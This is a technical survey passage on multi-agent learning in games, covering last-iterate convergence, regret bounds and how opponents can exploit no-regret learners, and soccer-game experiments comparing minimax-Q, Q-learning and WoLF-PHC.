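Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies in current use approach equilibrium, and most of the recent theory is about achieving it. In the best-studied method, optimistic multiplicative weights, the agent follows the usual multiplicative weights rule but counts the latest payoffs twice, as if it expected the next round to look like the last.

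This turns the outward spiral inward. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, it adds the same pull towards the centre that LOLA gets by predicting the opponent's next step. LOLA needs the opponent's parameters for this, while the optimistic rule needs only the agent's own payoffs. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium.

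It can be extremely slow, though. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) trace this to equilibria that use some action very rarely. On the way to such an equilibrium, the players spend many rounds near the edge of the strategy space, where they make almost no progress. If δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the time needed grows like e^(1/δ), and Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable for the algorithm. Constants aside, going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.05 multiplies the time by about 22,000.

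Cai and colleagues instead have players use their average strategies, since those can converge. Each player privately runs an ordinary learner and plays the average of all its recommendations so far. The learner needs to know how each action would have done against the other learner's latest recommendation, which nobody played. Because payoffs are linear, the player can calculate this in round t by multiplying the payoffs it has just seen by t and subtracting t − 1 times the payoffs from the round before. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private learner, the duality gap of the strategies actually played shrinks like 1/T, with no dependence on δ. The subtraction works only if the other player is also playing averages; otherwise, the recovered payoffs can be meaningless.

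All of these methods assume that the agent learns what each of its actions would have earned, but often it learns only the payoff of the action it took. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that last-iterate convergence is slower in this case if the players also can't see each other's actions. After T rounds, the gap of the strategies in use can't shrink faster than about T^(−1/4) in general, while the gap of the averages can shrink like T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at least 100 million rounds for the strategies in use and 10,000 for the averages.

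Learning is slower because an opponent near its equilibrium mixture makes the agent's actions nearly equal in value, so the agent learns almost nothing from each round about which is better. An opponent far from equilibrium would be more informative, but players who are guaranteed to converge do not stay there. If the agent can see the opponent's actions, it can estimate the whole payoff table and solve it, which restores the faster rate. For learners that see all their payoffs, the best attainable rate is still not fully understood, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

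### When the average is enough

If an agent uses self-play to compute a strategy for later use, it only needs its average play to converge. It can run fictitious play against itself for 20,100 rounds of matching pennies, keep only the action frequencies, and then draw a fresh action from them every round. No opponent can then win more than about 0.01 a round from it on average.

Averaging strategies is easy in a one-state game when the strategy is stored in a table. In a Markov game or in poker, the agent has to weight each past strategy in a given state by how likely that strategy was to reach that state. Averaging is even harder with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their strategies. Fiegel and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for the interest in last-iterate methods.

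A good average strategy does not protect an agent that plays for real while it learns, because the opponent faces the agent's current strategy. After 5,050 rounds of fictitious play, the agent has played heads exactly half the time and is about to play it 101 more times in a row. An opponent that also uses fictitious play matches it throughout that run, but loses those points over the next 102 rounds because it keeps playing heads after the agent has switched to tails. An opponent that tracks the counts the agent uses can predict each switch exactly and switch at the same time. From then on the agent loses every round, even though its long-run frequencies stay close to an even mixture.

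## What an adversary can take from a learner with a regret guarantee

In matching pennies, fictitious play loses every round to an opponent that tracks the same counts. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) point out in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* that an opponent can also win every round against any other learner that never randomises, by running a copy of it to predict each move. An agent that randomises can limit its losses, and theorists usually express that limit as a bound on regret.

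### External regret and multiplicative weights

External regret is the agent's shortfall against its best single action. If the agent plays aₜ in round t and the opponent plays oₜ, then after T rounds

external regret = max over a of Σₜ R(a, oₜ) − Σₜ R(aₜ, oₜ)

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows why this guarantee requires randomness. If the opponent can predict the agent's action, it can make that action pay 0 and every other action pay 1. The agent then earns nothing, while the action it chose least often would have paid 1 in at least half the rounds.

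Multiplicative weights is a no-regret learner, even though its strategies drift away from equilibrium in self-play. It gives each of its k actions a weight that depends on what the action would have earned so far:

weight of a = (1 + ε)^(total payoff of a / h)

The agent plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by (1 + ε)^(payoff/h), where ε is the learning rate and payoffs run from 0 to h, after adding a constant if necessary. This is the same as multiplying by e^(η × payoff), with η = ln(1 + ε)/h. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 and 1, an action's weight doubles every time it would have won.

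To prove the regret bound, we divide all payoffs by h so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at k.

1. In a round where the agent earns g on average, W grows by a factor of at most 1 + εg, because (1 + ε)^u ≤ 1 + εu for every payoff u between 0 and 1. This factor is at most e^(εg).
2. After T rounds, W is therefore at most k · e^(εG), where G is the agent's total.
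3. If the best single action has a total of B, its weight is (1 + ε)^B, and W is at least as large as that.
4. Taking logarithms gives B · ln(1 + ε) ≤ ln k + εG. Since ln(1 + ε) ≥ ε − ε², it follows that G ≥ (1 − ε)B − (ln k)/ε.

B is at most T, so the regret is at most εT + (ln k)/ε. This is smallest when ε = √(ln k / T), and in the original units the regret per round is then at most

2h · √(ln k / T)

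In rock-paper-scissors k is 3 and h is 2, so the bound is 0.133 points a round over 1,000 rounds and 0.013 over 100,000. No step of the proof depends on where the payoffs come from, so the bound holds even if the opponent chooses every move after studying everything the agent has done.

In a zero-sum game, a bound on regret is also a guarantee about winnings. Let q be the frequencies of the opponent's actions over the T rounds. These frequencies form a mixed strategy, and no mixed strategy can hold the agent's best response below the game value V. The agent's best single action would therefore have earned at least V a round, which means that

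agent's average payoff ≥ V − regret / T

In the long run, the agent gets what an equilibrium strategy guarantees without computing one, and it can get more against a weak opponent. Against the opponent that plays rock half the time, always-paper earns 0.25 points a round, so multiplicative weights earns at least 0.117 points a round over 1,000 rounds and 0.237 over 100,000. Its guarantee is weaker in short matches. An equilibrium strategy never loses on average, but under the regret bound multiplicative weights can lose up to 133 points in 1,000 rounds.

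The inequality implies that in a zero-sum game, no opponent can keep winning a fixed amount per round above the equilibrium payoff from a no-regret learner. This also explains why PHC-Exploiter could win a steady amount per round from policy hill-climbing but was reported to earn only the equilibrium payoff against multiplicative weights.

Often the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. The Exp3 algorithm divides that payoff by the probability with which it chose the action, and records 0 for the other actions. If the agent plays paper 20% of the time and paper would pay 1, it records 5 for paper in about one round out of five and 0 in the others, which averages to the true payoff of 1. Exp3 also explores a little, so that no probability becomes tiny and no estimate enormous. Hartline gives its regret per round as at most 2.63h · √(k ln k / T). In rock-paper-scissors, that bound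 is 0.30 per round over 1,000 rounds, more than twice the bound for an agent that sees every payoff.

### What the opponent can still win in a zero-sum game

By playing its equilibrium strategy, an opponent that knows the agent's algorithm can win, on average, at least the game value in each round, where the value is the opponent's payoff at equilibrium. Its total over the match is then at least the game value times the number of rounds, and it can exceed that amount by at most the agent's regret. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies how much of this possible excess the opponent can collect from an agent that uses multiplicative weights.

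An adversary can win some points without planning. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that loses to the other three. The agent doesn't know this at first, so it starts by playing the fourth action a quarter of the time. The adversary plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and wins a point whenever the agent uses the bad action. The agent uses it less as evidence builds up, and the total loss comes to about ln(4/3)/η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, that is 29 points, nearly all of them lost in the first few hundred rounds. A smaller step size slows learning and increases the loss. If the agent updated continuously instead of once a round, a constant strategy like this would be the best the adversary could do.

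Ordinary rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies have no bad actions for the agent to unlearn, so an opponent who always plays the equilibrium wins nothing extra. The opponent can still exploit the agent's delay in adjusting. Suppose the agent wins when the pennies match, and both players start with no history. The opponent plays heads, and the agent, still mixing evenly, breaks even on average. The agent's weights now favour heads by a margin of tanh(η), which is roughly η. The opponent then plays tails and wins that margin on average. The two rounds cancel in the agent's record, so the agent goes back to mixing evenly and the opponent repeats the two moves. The opponent earns about η/2 a round for as long as the game lasts.

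For payoffs between −1 and 1, the results of Assos and colleagues cap the opponent's total surplus at (ln k)/η + ηT/2. A large step size η lets the opponent gain more by alternating, and a small one prolongs the learning phase. The cap is lowest at η = √(2 ln k / T), where it equals √(2T ln k). In 100,000 rounds of matching pennies, the cap is 372 points, and the alternating opponent would win 186 points, or about 0.002 a round.

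*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, April 2026) extends both tricks to a whole family of learners. Each learner plays the mixture that would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty for extreme mixtures. Multiplicative weights uses one such penalty. With a quadratic penalty, the agent drops a bad action completely after a finite time, whereas multiplicative weights only makes it rarer. For a fixed opponent strategy, the surplus grows in proportion to the number of bad actions divided by η.

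They also showed that when payoffs are drawn at random and each player has ten actions, an alternating strategy with a surplus proportional to ηT exists with a probability of at least 98.9%. But the guaranteed constant of proportionality is below one trillionth, so the theorem shows how the surplus grows but gives little indication of its size in a real match. They also corrected the 2024 paper's estimate of how long it takes to compute the best constant strategy, because the time grows with the length of the game.

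### Manipulation when the game is not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, the opponent's natural target is its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a mixed strategy when the agent best-responds to it. The definition assumes that the agent breaks ties between best responses in the opponent's favor. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the game value. In other games, it is at least as high as the opponent's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

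Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The opponent only has to play a fixed mixture close to its Stackelberg strategy in every round. A learner that kept playing anything other than its best response to that mixture would build up regret, so it ends up playing the best response in nearly every round. Bully is a version of this strategy that uses a single action, which in the game of chicken is to defect.

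Can the opponent do better by changing its play over time? Deng and colleagues found that it can, against what they call mean-based learners. These are learners that hardly ever play an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best total, and they include multiplicative weights and Exp3. Here is their game with one small payoff set to 0.1. Each cell lists the agent's payoff and then the opponent's:

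| | Opponent plays top | Opponent plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays left | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Agent plays middle | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Agent plays right | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The opponent would like to play bottom while the agent plays right, which gives the opponent a payoff of 2. But if it commits to bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it commits to bottom half the time or less, the agent's best response leaves the opponent with an average payoff of 0 or below. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

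Now suppose the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far, and the opponent plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500:

| Rounds | Opponent | Agent | Opponent earns | Totals for left, middle, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The opponent averages 0.9 a round instead of 0. Its play in the first half gave middle a very poor record, which the agent needs the whole second half to offset. During the last 450 rounds, middle would have earned the agent 1 a round.

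The agent's external regret is nevertheless zero. It earned 50 points in the first stretch, lost 50 in the second and earned nothing in the third, and no single action played throughout would have earned more than 0. Multiplicative weights switches actions more gradually. This reduces the opponent's profit by a fraction that shrinks as the game gets longer.

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) use a linear program to find the most that an opponent can extract from any no-regret learner. A specially built no-regret learner does give up that much, but they show that in some games multiplicative weights and related algorithms give up less.

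An opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value even when the learner has low regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds, which is a stronger guarantee than low external regret over the whole game. Fikioris and colleagues give the example of online gradient ascent, which has this guarantee. In a game with three actions per player, an opponent that switches actions whenever the learner's strategy becomes pure earns 1/2 a round, although the opponent's Stackelberg value is 1/3.

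### Swap regret closes the gap

External regret asks whether one action could have replaced all of the agent's actions. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action:

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [ R(π(aₜ), oₜ) − R(aₜ, oₜ) ]

Here π maps each action to a substitute, which may be the action itself. In the 1,000-round example, the agent would have earned 450 more points if it had played middle every time it played right. Its swap regret is therefore 450, while its external regret is 0.

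Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any learner with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The agent runs one copy of the learner for each of its k actions. In every round:

1. Each copy recommends a mixed strategy.
2. The agent looks for a mixture α that reproduces itself. If it picks a copy at random according to α and then follows that copy's recommendation, the resulting action must again have distribution α. Such a mixture always exists.
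3. The agent draws its action from α.
4. The copy for action a receives the round's payoffs multiplied by α(a), so it learns mainly from rounds in which the agent was likely to play a.

The copy for action a has low external regret, so no single substitute would have done much better in the rounds credited to a. Adding up the regrets of the k copies bounds the swap regret. With a suitable learner, the swap regret per round is at most 2h · √(k ln k / T), which is 0.23 for 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

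In Deng and colleagues' game, this defeats the opponent's plan. As Hartline explains, when the agent first switches to right, the copy responsible for right has almost no history. Its data then come only from rounds in which the opponent plays bottom, so it soon recommends middle. The bad results that the opponent built up for middle are in the history of the copy for left.

Deng and colleagues proved that in every two-player game with finitely many actions, an opponent can earn at most about its Stackelberg value on average against a learner with no swap regret. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played b, the frequencies of the opponent's moves form a mixed strategy, and b is almost a best response to it because the learner has almost no swap regret. The opponent could have committed to that strategy in advance, so it earned at most about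 its Stackelberg value on average in those rounds. The same is true for every other action, and hence for the whole game.

If the agent has only two actions, low external regret is enough to guarantee low swap regret. The only option that swap regret adds is exchanging the two actions everywhere. The gain from this exchange is the sum of the gains from always playing the first action and from always playing the second, and low external regret keeps both small.

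Low swap regret is also necessary for a learner to be safe from manipulation in all two-player games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proved that if a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value against that learner. The game has 2ᴺ opponent actions when the learner has N, and its payoffs are designed around that learner's weakness, so a learner with high swap regret may still be safe in a particular game.

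Low swap regret can take a long time to give useful protection. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, but the opponent earns 1 in each round that it plays up and the agent plays left. Against up, the agent would do better playing right, but only by a small amount, say 0.01. An agent that always plays left against up has a swap regret of 0.01 a round, yet it gives the opponent 1 a round. The cap on the opponent's payoff has little effect until the agent's regret is well below 0.01.

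### Where swap regret is not enough

The theorem depends on there being only one learner and one opponent, no private information, and no link between rounds except what the players remember.

An agent may have private information that changes from round to round, such as how much it values an item for sale. Running a separate low-swap-regret learner for each possible type of information does not always protect it. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which an opponent beats its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round against such an agent. They define a stronger notion, polytope swap regret, that restores the cap at the Stackelberg value. Their algorithm has to account for every rule that assigns an action to each type, and there are about 1.6 million of these with 13 types and 3 actions.

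When several independent learners face one opponent, low swap regret for each learner no longer protects the group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that do. If every learner follows the prescribed algorithm, the opponent gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy. The learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves in every round, and Collina and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can avoid this difficulty under standard assumptions about computation.

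A learner with a budget, such as an advertiser bidding in online auctions, can't guarantee low external regret against every opponent, because it can't know whether to save money for better opportunities later. Fikioris and colleagues give a learner for this setting that is still safe from manipulation. It forecasts the payoffs and costs that the opponent's next move will produce and plays its best affordable reply. The forecasts must be right on average over the rounds in which they lead to the same reply, a property that also protects low-swap-regret learners.

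An agent may also have reasons not to want low swap regret. Brown and colleagues consider a player who knows that the other player is a no-swap-regret learner. If both players are no-swap-regret learners, then in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one of them would do substantially better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are among the exceptions, because their Stackelberg value equals the game value.

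An adversary that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may have trouble finding its Stackelberg strategy. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which the number of rounds this takes is polynomial in the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponential against a mean-based learner. Mean-based learners are slow to reveal their best responses because of their long memory, which also makes them easy to manipulate.

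### How hard it is to compute the best manipulation

Deng and colleagues describe the search for the best manipulation as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on the total payoff of each of its actions so far. These totals define a point, and each opponent strategy moves the point in a certain direction. The learner's action depends on which region the point is in, so the opponent looks for a path that keeps the point for as long as possible in regions where the learner's action suits the opponent. They left open how to compute the best path.

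The 2024 paper by Assos and colleagues gave a first negative answer for a player facing fictitious play. Its proof concerns whether the player earns 1 in every round or misses out once, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that comes very close to the best result. Fictitious play is also not a no-regret learner.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limitations. They proved that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for planning against multiplicative weights falls short of the best plan by some constant amount per round in some games. Their proof turns a travelling-salesman problem with all distances 1 or 2 into a game where the opponent's actions are the roads between cities. A good plan for the opponent would then give a short route, which is known to be hard to find.

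This protects the agent only weakly, because the theorem is a worst-case result and its constant may be small. The opponent may still find a plan that earns nearly as much as the best one. The plan in Deng and colleagues' game has only two phases. Other researchers have found efficient methods for games with two actions per player and for repeated auctions between a seller and a no-regret buyer.

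### Opponents that react: policy regret

Regret compares the agent's result with what another choice would have achieved against the same opponent moves, but an opponent that reacts would have moved differently. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* using the prisoner's dilemma, where each player receives 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection.

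If both players use tit-for-tat, they cooperate and earn 0.6 in every round. External regret is measured against the opponent's actual moves, which were all cooperation, and defecting against those moves would have earned more in every round. The agent's external regret therefore grows steadily. If the agent always defects, tit-for-tat defects too from the second round on, and the agent earns 0.2. Its external regret is then zero, because defection is the best reply to an opponent that defects. Always defecting therefore has lower external regret than tit-for-tat, even though it earns a third as much.

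The same problem occurs in zero-sum games. The alternating opponent in matching pennies wins a little from multiplicative weights, although an agent that remembered the previous round would beat it every time. Regret doesn't measure this missed payoff, because always playing heads or always playing tails earns 0 on average against alternation. The agent's payoff is still guaranteed to approach the game value, but it may be missing a full point in every round.

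Policy regret, which Merhav and colleagues introduced in 2002 and Arora and colleagues developed in 2012, accounts for the opponent's reactions. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by playing one action throughout, with the opponent responding to that action. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects has a policy regret of about 0.4 a round, because always cooperating would have earned 0.6. The early guarantees apply when the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's last m actions.

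Comparing the agent only with constant actions is still too weak a test against some opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, every constant action loses to an opponent that always plays whatever beats the agent's previous action, so an agent that breaks even against it has no policy regret. Yet repeating rock, scissors, paper in that order would have won every round after the first.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose repeated policy regret, which compares the agent with strategies that may depend on the history and change over time:

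repeated policy regret = (most that an allowed alternative strategy would have earned, with the opponents reacting to it) − (what the agent earned)

They prove that no agent can keep this low without restrictions on memory and change. The alternative strategies may change only slowly over time, and neither they nor the opponents may react in arbitrarily different ways to every history. The grim strategy illustrates why opponents must be restricted, since a single defection against it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 a round for the rest of the game.

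Limiting the opponent to a short memory doesn't solve this. An opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round remembers just one round, but after a single defection it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of past rounds to fade. If two histories agree in their last L rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, anything that happened before the last 21 rounds can change a probability by only about 10%.

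Even tit-for-tat fails this test, because it cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others. A version that copies the agent's last move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise passes with γ = 0.9. The requirement is reasonable for noisy, forgetful opponents, but it excludes a calculating adversary with a perfect memory. Low repeated policy regret therefore guarantees that the agent will exploit or cooperate with reactive opponents, but the agent needs another guarantee for the worst case.

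Minimising repeated policy regret is difficult because each strategy affects the payoffs of many later rounds. One of Liu and colleagues' algorithms treats the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game. It requires opponents to change their strategies slowly and to play every action with at least some minimum probability. If the total change in the opponents' strategies stays fixed, halving the regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. In experiments with games such as the stag hunt, where two players do best if they trust each other to cooperate, agents that minimised repeated policy regret found more cooperative solutions with higher payoffs.

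### Regret in Markov games

In a Markov game, the natural counterpart of the best single action is the best fixed policy in hindsight. Suppose the players play K episodes of H steps each. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) shows that competing with this policy can be hopeless. For every learning algorithm there is a case with a number of states proportional to H, and a fixed number of actions, in which the regret is at least proportional to

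min( √(2ᴴ · K), K )

Until K reaches 2ᴴ, the smaller term is K, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes and the agent makes no real progress. This lasts for about a million episodes with 20 steps and about a billion with 30. Apart from logarithmic factors, √(2ᴴ · K) is also the regret of Exp3 in a one-state game with 2ᴴ actions, one for each sequence of H choices between two actions. So in the worst case the agent can do little better than treat every complete sequence of moves as a separate action.

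For this reason, *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* measures the agent against the game value. The game value depends only on the rules, which stay the same while the opponent changes, so everything the agent learns about the rules remains useful, as it does in R-max. The best policy in hindsight also depends on what the opponent would have done in states the agent never reached.

If the opponent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, finding the best response is easy, because the game reduces to a Markov decision process. It can be much harder if the fixed opponent remembers earlier steps of the episode. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) constructs games with two states and two actions per player in which an efficient way to learn the best response would also solve learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden set of bits from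 unreliable reports on whether their sum is odd or even. Researchers believe that no efficient method for this problem exists. The paper concludes that, if so, no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret against adversarial opponents in Markov games.

According to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), an agent that sees only its opponent's actions can't compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight without an impractical amount of data. This holds even if the opponent switches among a limited number of policies that depend only on the current state.

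The agent can do better if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, including what it would have done in states that never came up. Regret then grows only like √K, as long as either the opponent has few policies to choose from or the agent compares itself with a class of policies that is not too large. When both sets are large, an exponential lower bound applies again. Achieving low regret also remains computationally hard in general, even when the agent has enough data.

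Liu and colleagues' 2026 algorithm for slowly changing opponents also depends on seeing the opponents' strategies, since it uses their probabilities from each round to correct the next one. Opponents in real matches rarely reveal these probabilities, and an adversary has good reason to hide them. The agent then has to estimate the probabilities from observed actions, which introduces delays and errors.

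## Frozen policies and continuing learners in grid soccer

Regret bounds count everything an agent wins and loses while it learns, but experimenters often train an agent, switch off its learning, and test the frozen policy. Freezing the policy can reverse which algorithm does better. Littman compared minimax-Q with plain Q-learning on a simple soccer game, and Uther and Veloso did the same on another version of it. Littman froze his agents after training, and minimax-Q did better against opponents trained to beat them. Uther and Veloso let both players keep learning, and plain Q-learning won.

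### Littman's test: train, freeze, attack

Littman's soccer game has one player per team on a grid of four rows and five columns. At every step, both players choose to stand still or move one square north, south, east or west, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A player scores one point by carrying the ball into the goal. The players then return to their starting positions, and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball.

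A good defence is to stand where the attacker is trying to go. In one position Littman describes, the attacker can stand still or move south. A defender that can predict this choice can block the attacker forever, so the attacker must choose at random to guarantee an opening.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used Q-learning, and one of each pair trained against a player that moved at random, the other against a learning copy of itself. He then froze all four and played each for 100,000 steps against three opponents:

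- the random player;
- a hand-built player with fixed rules for scoring and blocking;
- a challenger, which was a new Q-learner trained against that particular frozen policy.

In the tests, every step had a 10% chance of ending the game as a draw, to imitate the discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the share of decided games that each policy won, and how many decided games there were:

| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random | Minimax-Q, trained against itself | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against itself |
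|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% of 6,500 | 99.3% of 7,200 | 99.4% of 11,300 | 99.5% of 8,600 |
| Hand-built player | 48.1% of 4,300 | 53.7% of 5,300 | 26.1% of 14,300 | 76.3% of 3,300 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0% of 4,300 | 37.5% of 4,400 | 0% of 5,500 | 0% of 1,200 |

Every policy beat the random player, but the Q-learner trained against that player scored far more often than the others, which is the usual benefit of best-responding to a weak opponent.

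The hand-built player beat one Q-learner easily and lost heavily to the other. Littman examined the two policies and attributed the difference to luck. The Q-learner trained against itself had happened to learn a defence that was perfect against this opponent, and he thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result. He trained only one policy of each kind, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference came from the training partner and how much from chance.

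The challengers matter most for the dispute. A frozen policy is a fixed part of the challenger's environment, so Q-learning is a sound way to look for a best response to it. The challenger's result then gives a rough measure of the policy's exploitability. The game treats both players alike, so a true minimax policy should at least break even against any challenger. The minimax-Q policies did worse, which Littman took as a sign that a million steps had not been enough. With 760 combinations of positions and possession and 25 pairs of actions in each, minimax-Q has 19,000 entries to learn, compared with 3,800 for a Q-learner. A million steps update each minimax-Q entry only about 53 times on average.

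Neither Q-learning policy scored against its challenger. Q-learning ends with one fixed action in each state, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence.

The percentages exaggerate the gap, though. The Q-learner that trained against itself never scored, but it conceded only 1,200 goals in 100,000 steps. The minimax-Q policy that trained against itself scored about 1,650 and conceded about 2,750, finishing 1,100 goals behind, and the other minimax-Q policy finished about 1,290 behind. By goal difference, the self-trained Q-learner therefore lost about as heavily as the two minimax-Q policies. Only the Q-learner trained against the random player, which finished 5,500 goals behind, was clearly more exploitable. A stronger challenger might have found larger weaknesses in any of the four.

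### Both players keep learning

Uther and Veloso's game, Hexcer, uses a larger board of hexagonal cells, and each player moves to one of six neighbouring cells. If both players try to enter the same cell, one of them, chosen at random, gets it and takes the ball if the other was carrying it. Littman recalls that Uther argued for hexagons because he thought play on a square grid stays in the middle of the field.

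Both players began with no knowledge and learned throughout a match of 100,000 games, choosing a random action 5% of the time. Uther and Veloso counted the two halves separately, the first to show how fast each algorithm learned and the second to show how well it eventually played. They ran every match 20 times. The figures are the average share of games won by the first-named player:

| Match | First 50,000 games | Second 50,000 games | All games |
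|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning against minimax-Q | 73% | 55% | 64% |
| Opponent Modelling Q against Q-learning | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Opponent Modelling Q against minimax-Q | 68% | 57% | 62% |

Minimax-Q lost both its matches but closed much of the gap in the second half. Uther and Veloso blame its slow start on the size of its table, which has 36 entries per state, compared with six for Q-learning. A longer match would probably have brought it closer to an even score. In the first half, Opponent Modelling Q's lead over Q-learning varied so much from run to run, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, that it was not significant at the 1% level.

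A fourth algorithm, prioritized sweeping, records how often each action led to each next state, and after every move it uses the record to recompute the values whose inputs have changed most. It won 89% of its games against Q-learning, 91% against minimax-Q and 86% against Opponent Modelling Q. In Hexcer, then, a learner gained far more by using its data well than by choosing correctly between a worst-case rule and a best response.

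### Can continued learning replace a mixed strategy?

Uther and Veloso argue that a Q-learner doesn't need an explicit mixed strategy as long as it keeps updating. If the attacker can stand still or move south and learns to move south, the defender learns to block that move. The attacker's estimate for moving south then falls until standing still looks better, and the defender has to learn to block that too. Over many visits, the attacker uses both actions in proportions that come close to the best mixture.

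If learning stops, the attacker keeps playing whichever action it preferred at that moment, and a challenger has as long as it needs to learn how to counter it. Uther and Veloso accept that an explicit mixed strategy is an advantage in this case. They add that Opponent Modelling Q would fail in the same way, because it also plays a single best action at any given time.

This explains how both experiments can be right. But a player can use its actions in the right proportions and still be easy to predict. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent can predict a fictitious player's moves by tracking the same counts it does. None of the Hexcer players tried to work out when the other would switch. Their results show that continued learning is good enough against an opponent that learns in a similar way, but give little reason to expect the same against one that anticipates the learning.

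Littman warned of such opponents in 1994 and suggested finding one for his own Q-learner as future research. PHC-Exploiter later served as one against policy hill-climbing in matching pennies. None of the soccer tests described here includes such an opponent.

### Best-response learners that can be frozen

Littman's Q-learners failed against their challengers because they could not randomise. A learner can aim at a best response and still randomise. WoLF-PHC, for example, learns a best response but stores a mixed strategy, so its policy may still be sensible when learning stops.

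Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, tested it on Littman's game with nearly the same design. Each agent trained against a copy of itself for a million steps, and a Q-learning challenger then trained against the frozen policy. Policy hill-climbers circle the equilibrium, so a single snapshot might be unusually strong. Bowling therefore continued training for another 250,000 steps, tested the policy every 50,000, and counted only the worst result. He averaged over 50 training runs.

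WoLF-PHC came close to winning half its games against the challengers, and closer still with two million steps of training. Plain policy hill-climbing did worse with either of WoLF-PHC's two step sizes, so WoLF-PHC's advantage came from changing the step size at the right times. Training plain policy hill-climbing for longer, even up to three million steps, hardly helped, which suggests that its strategies kept swinging widely.

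Bowling notes that WoLF-PHC approached equilibrium about as fast as Littman's minimax-Q, whose better policy won 37.5% of its games. He considers the comparison indirect because Littman's learning rate shrank too quickly for WoLF-PHC to use. Bowling also kept the worst of several snapshots, while Littman tested only one. Still, the result is notable for an algorithm that neither solves matrix games nor records the opponent's actions.

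WoLF-PHC also ended up fairly close to equilibrium when it trained against plain policy hill-climbing or Q-learning, even though neither settles in self-play. In *QL2, a Simple Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Frénay and Saerens (2008) report another method that, like minimax-Q, reaches optimal mixed policies, using a gradient-based update that takes little computation.

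### Different learners against each other

Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, ran a broader comparison in which the agents kept learning throughout. They ran minimax-Q, WoLF-PHC and R-max for four million rounds, each against itself and against the other two. They used three games other than soccer. In two, an attacker tries to get past a defender to the far side of a small grid, and in the third, one player tries to catch the other.

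In the first game, on a 3 × 3 grid, the attacker gets 40 points for reaching the far column and 15 for any other move, while the defender gets 40 minus the attacker's points. An attacker playing the minimax strategy averages about 21.4 points a move, so it scores on roughly one move in four. All three algorithms came close to this value when playing against copies of themselves.

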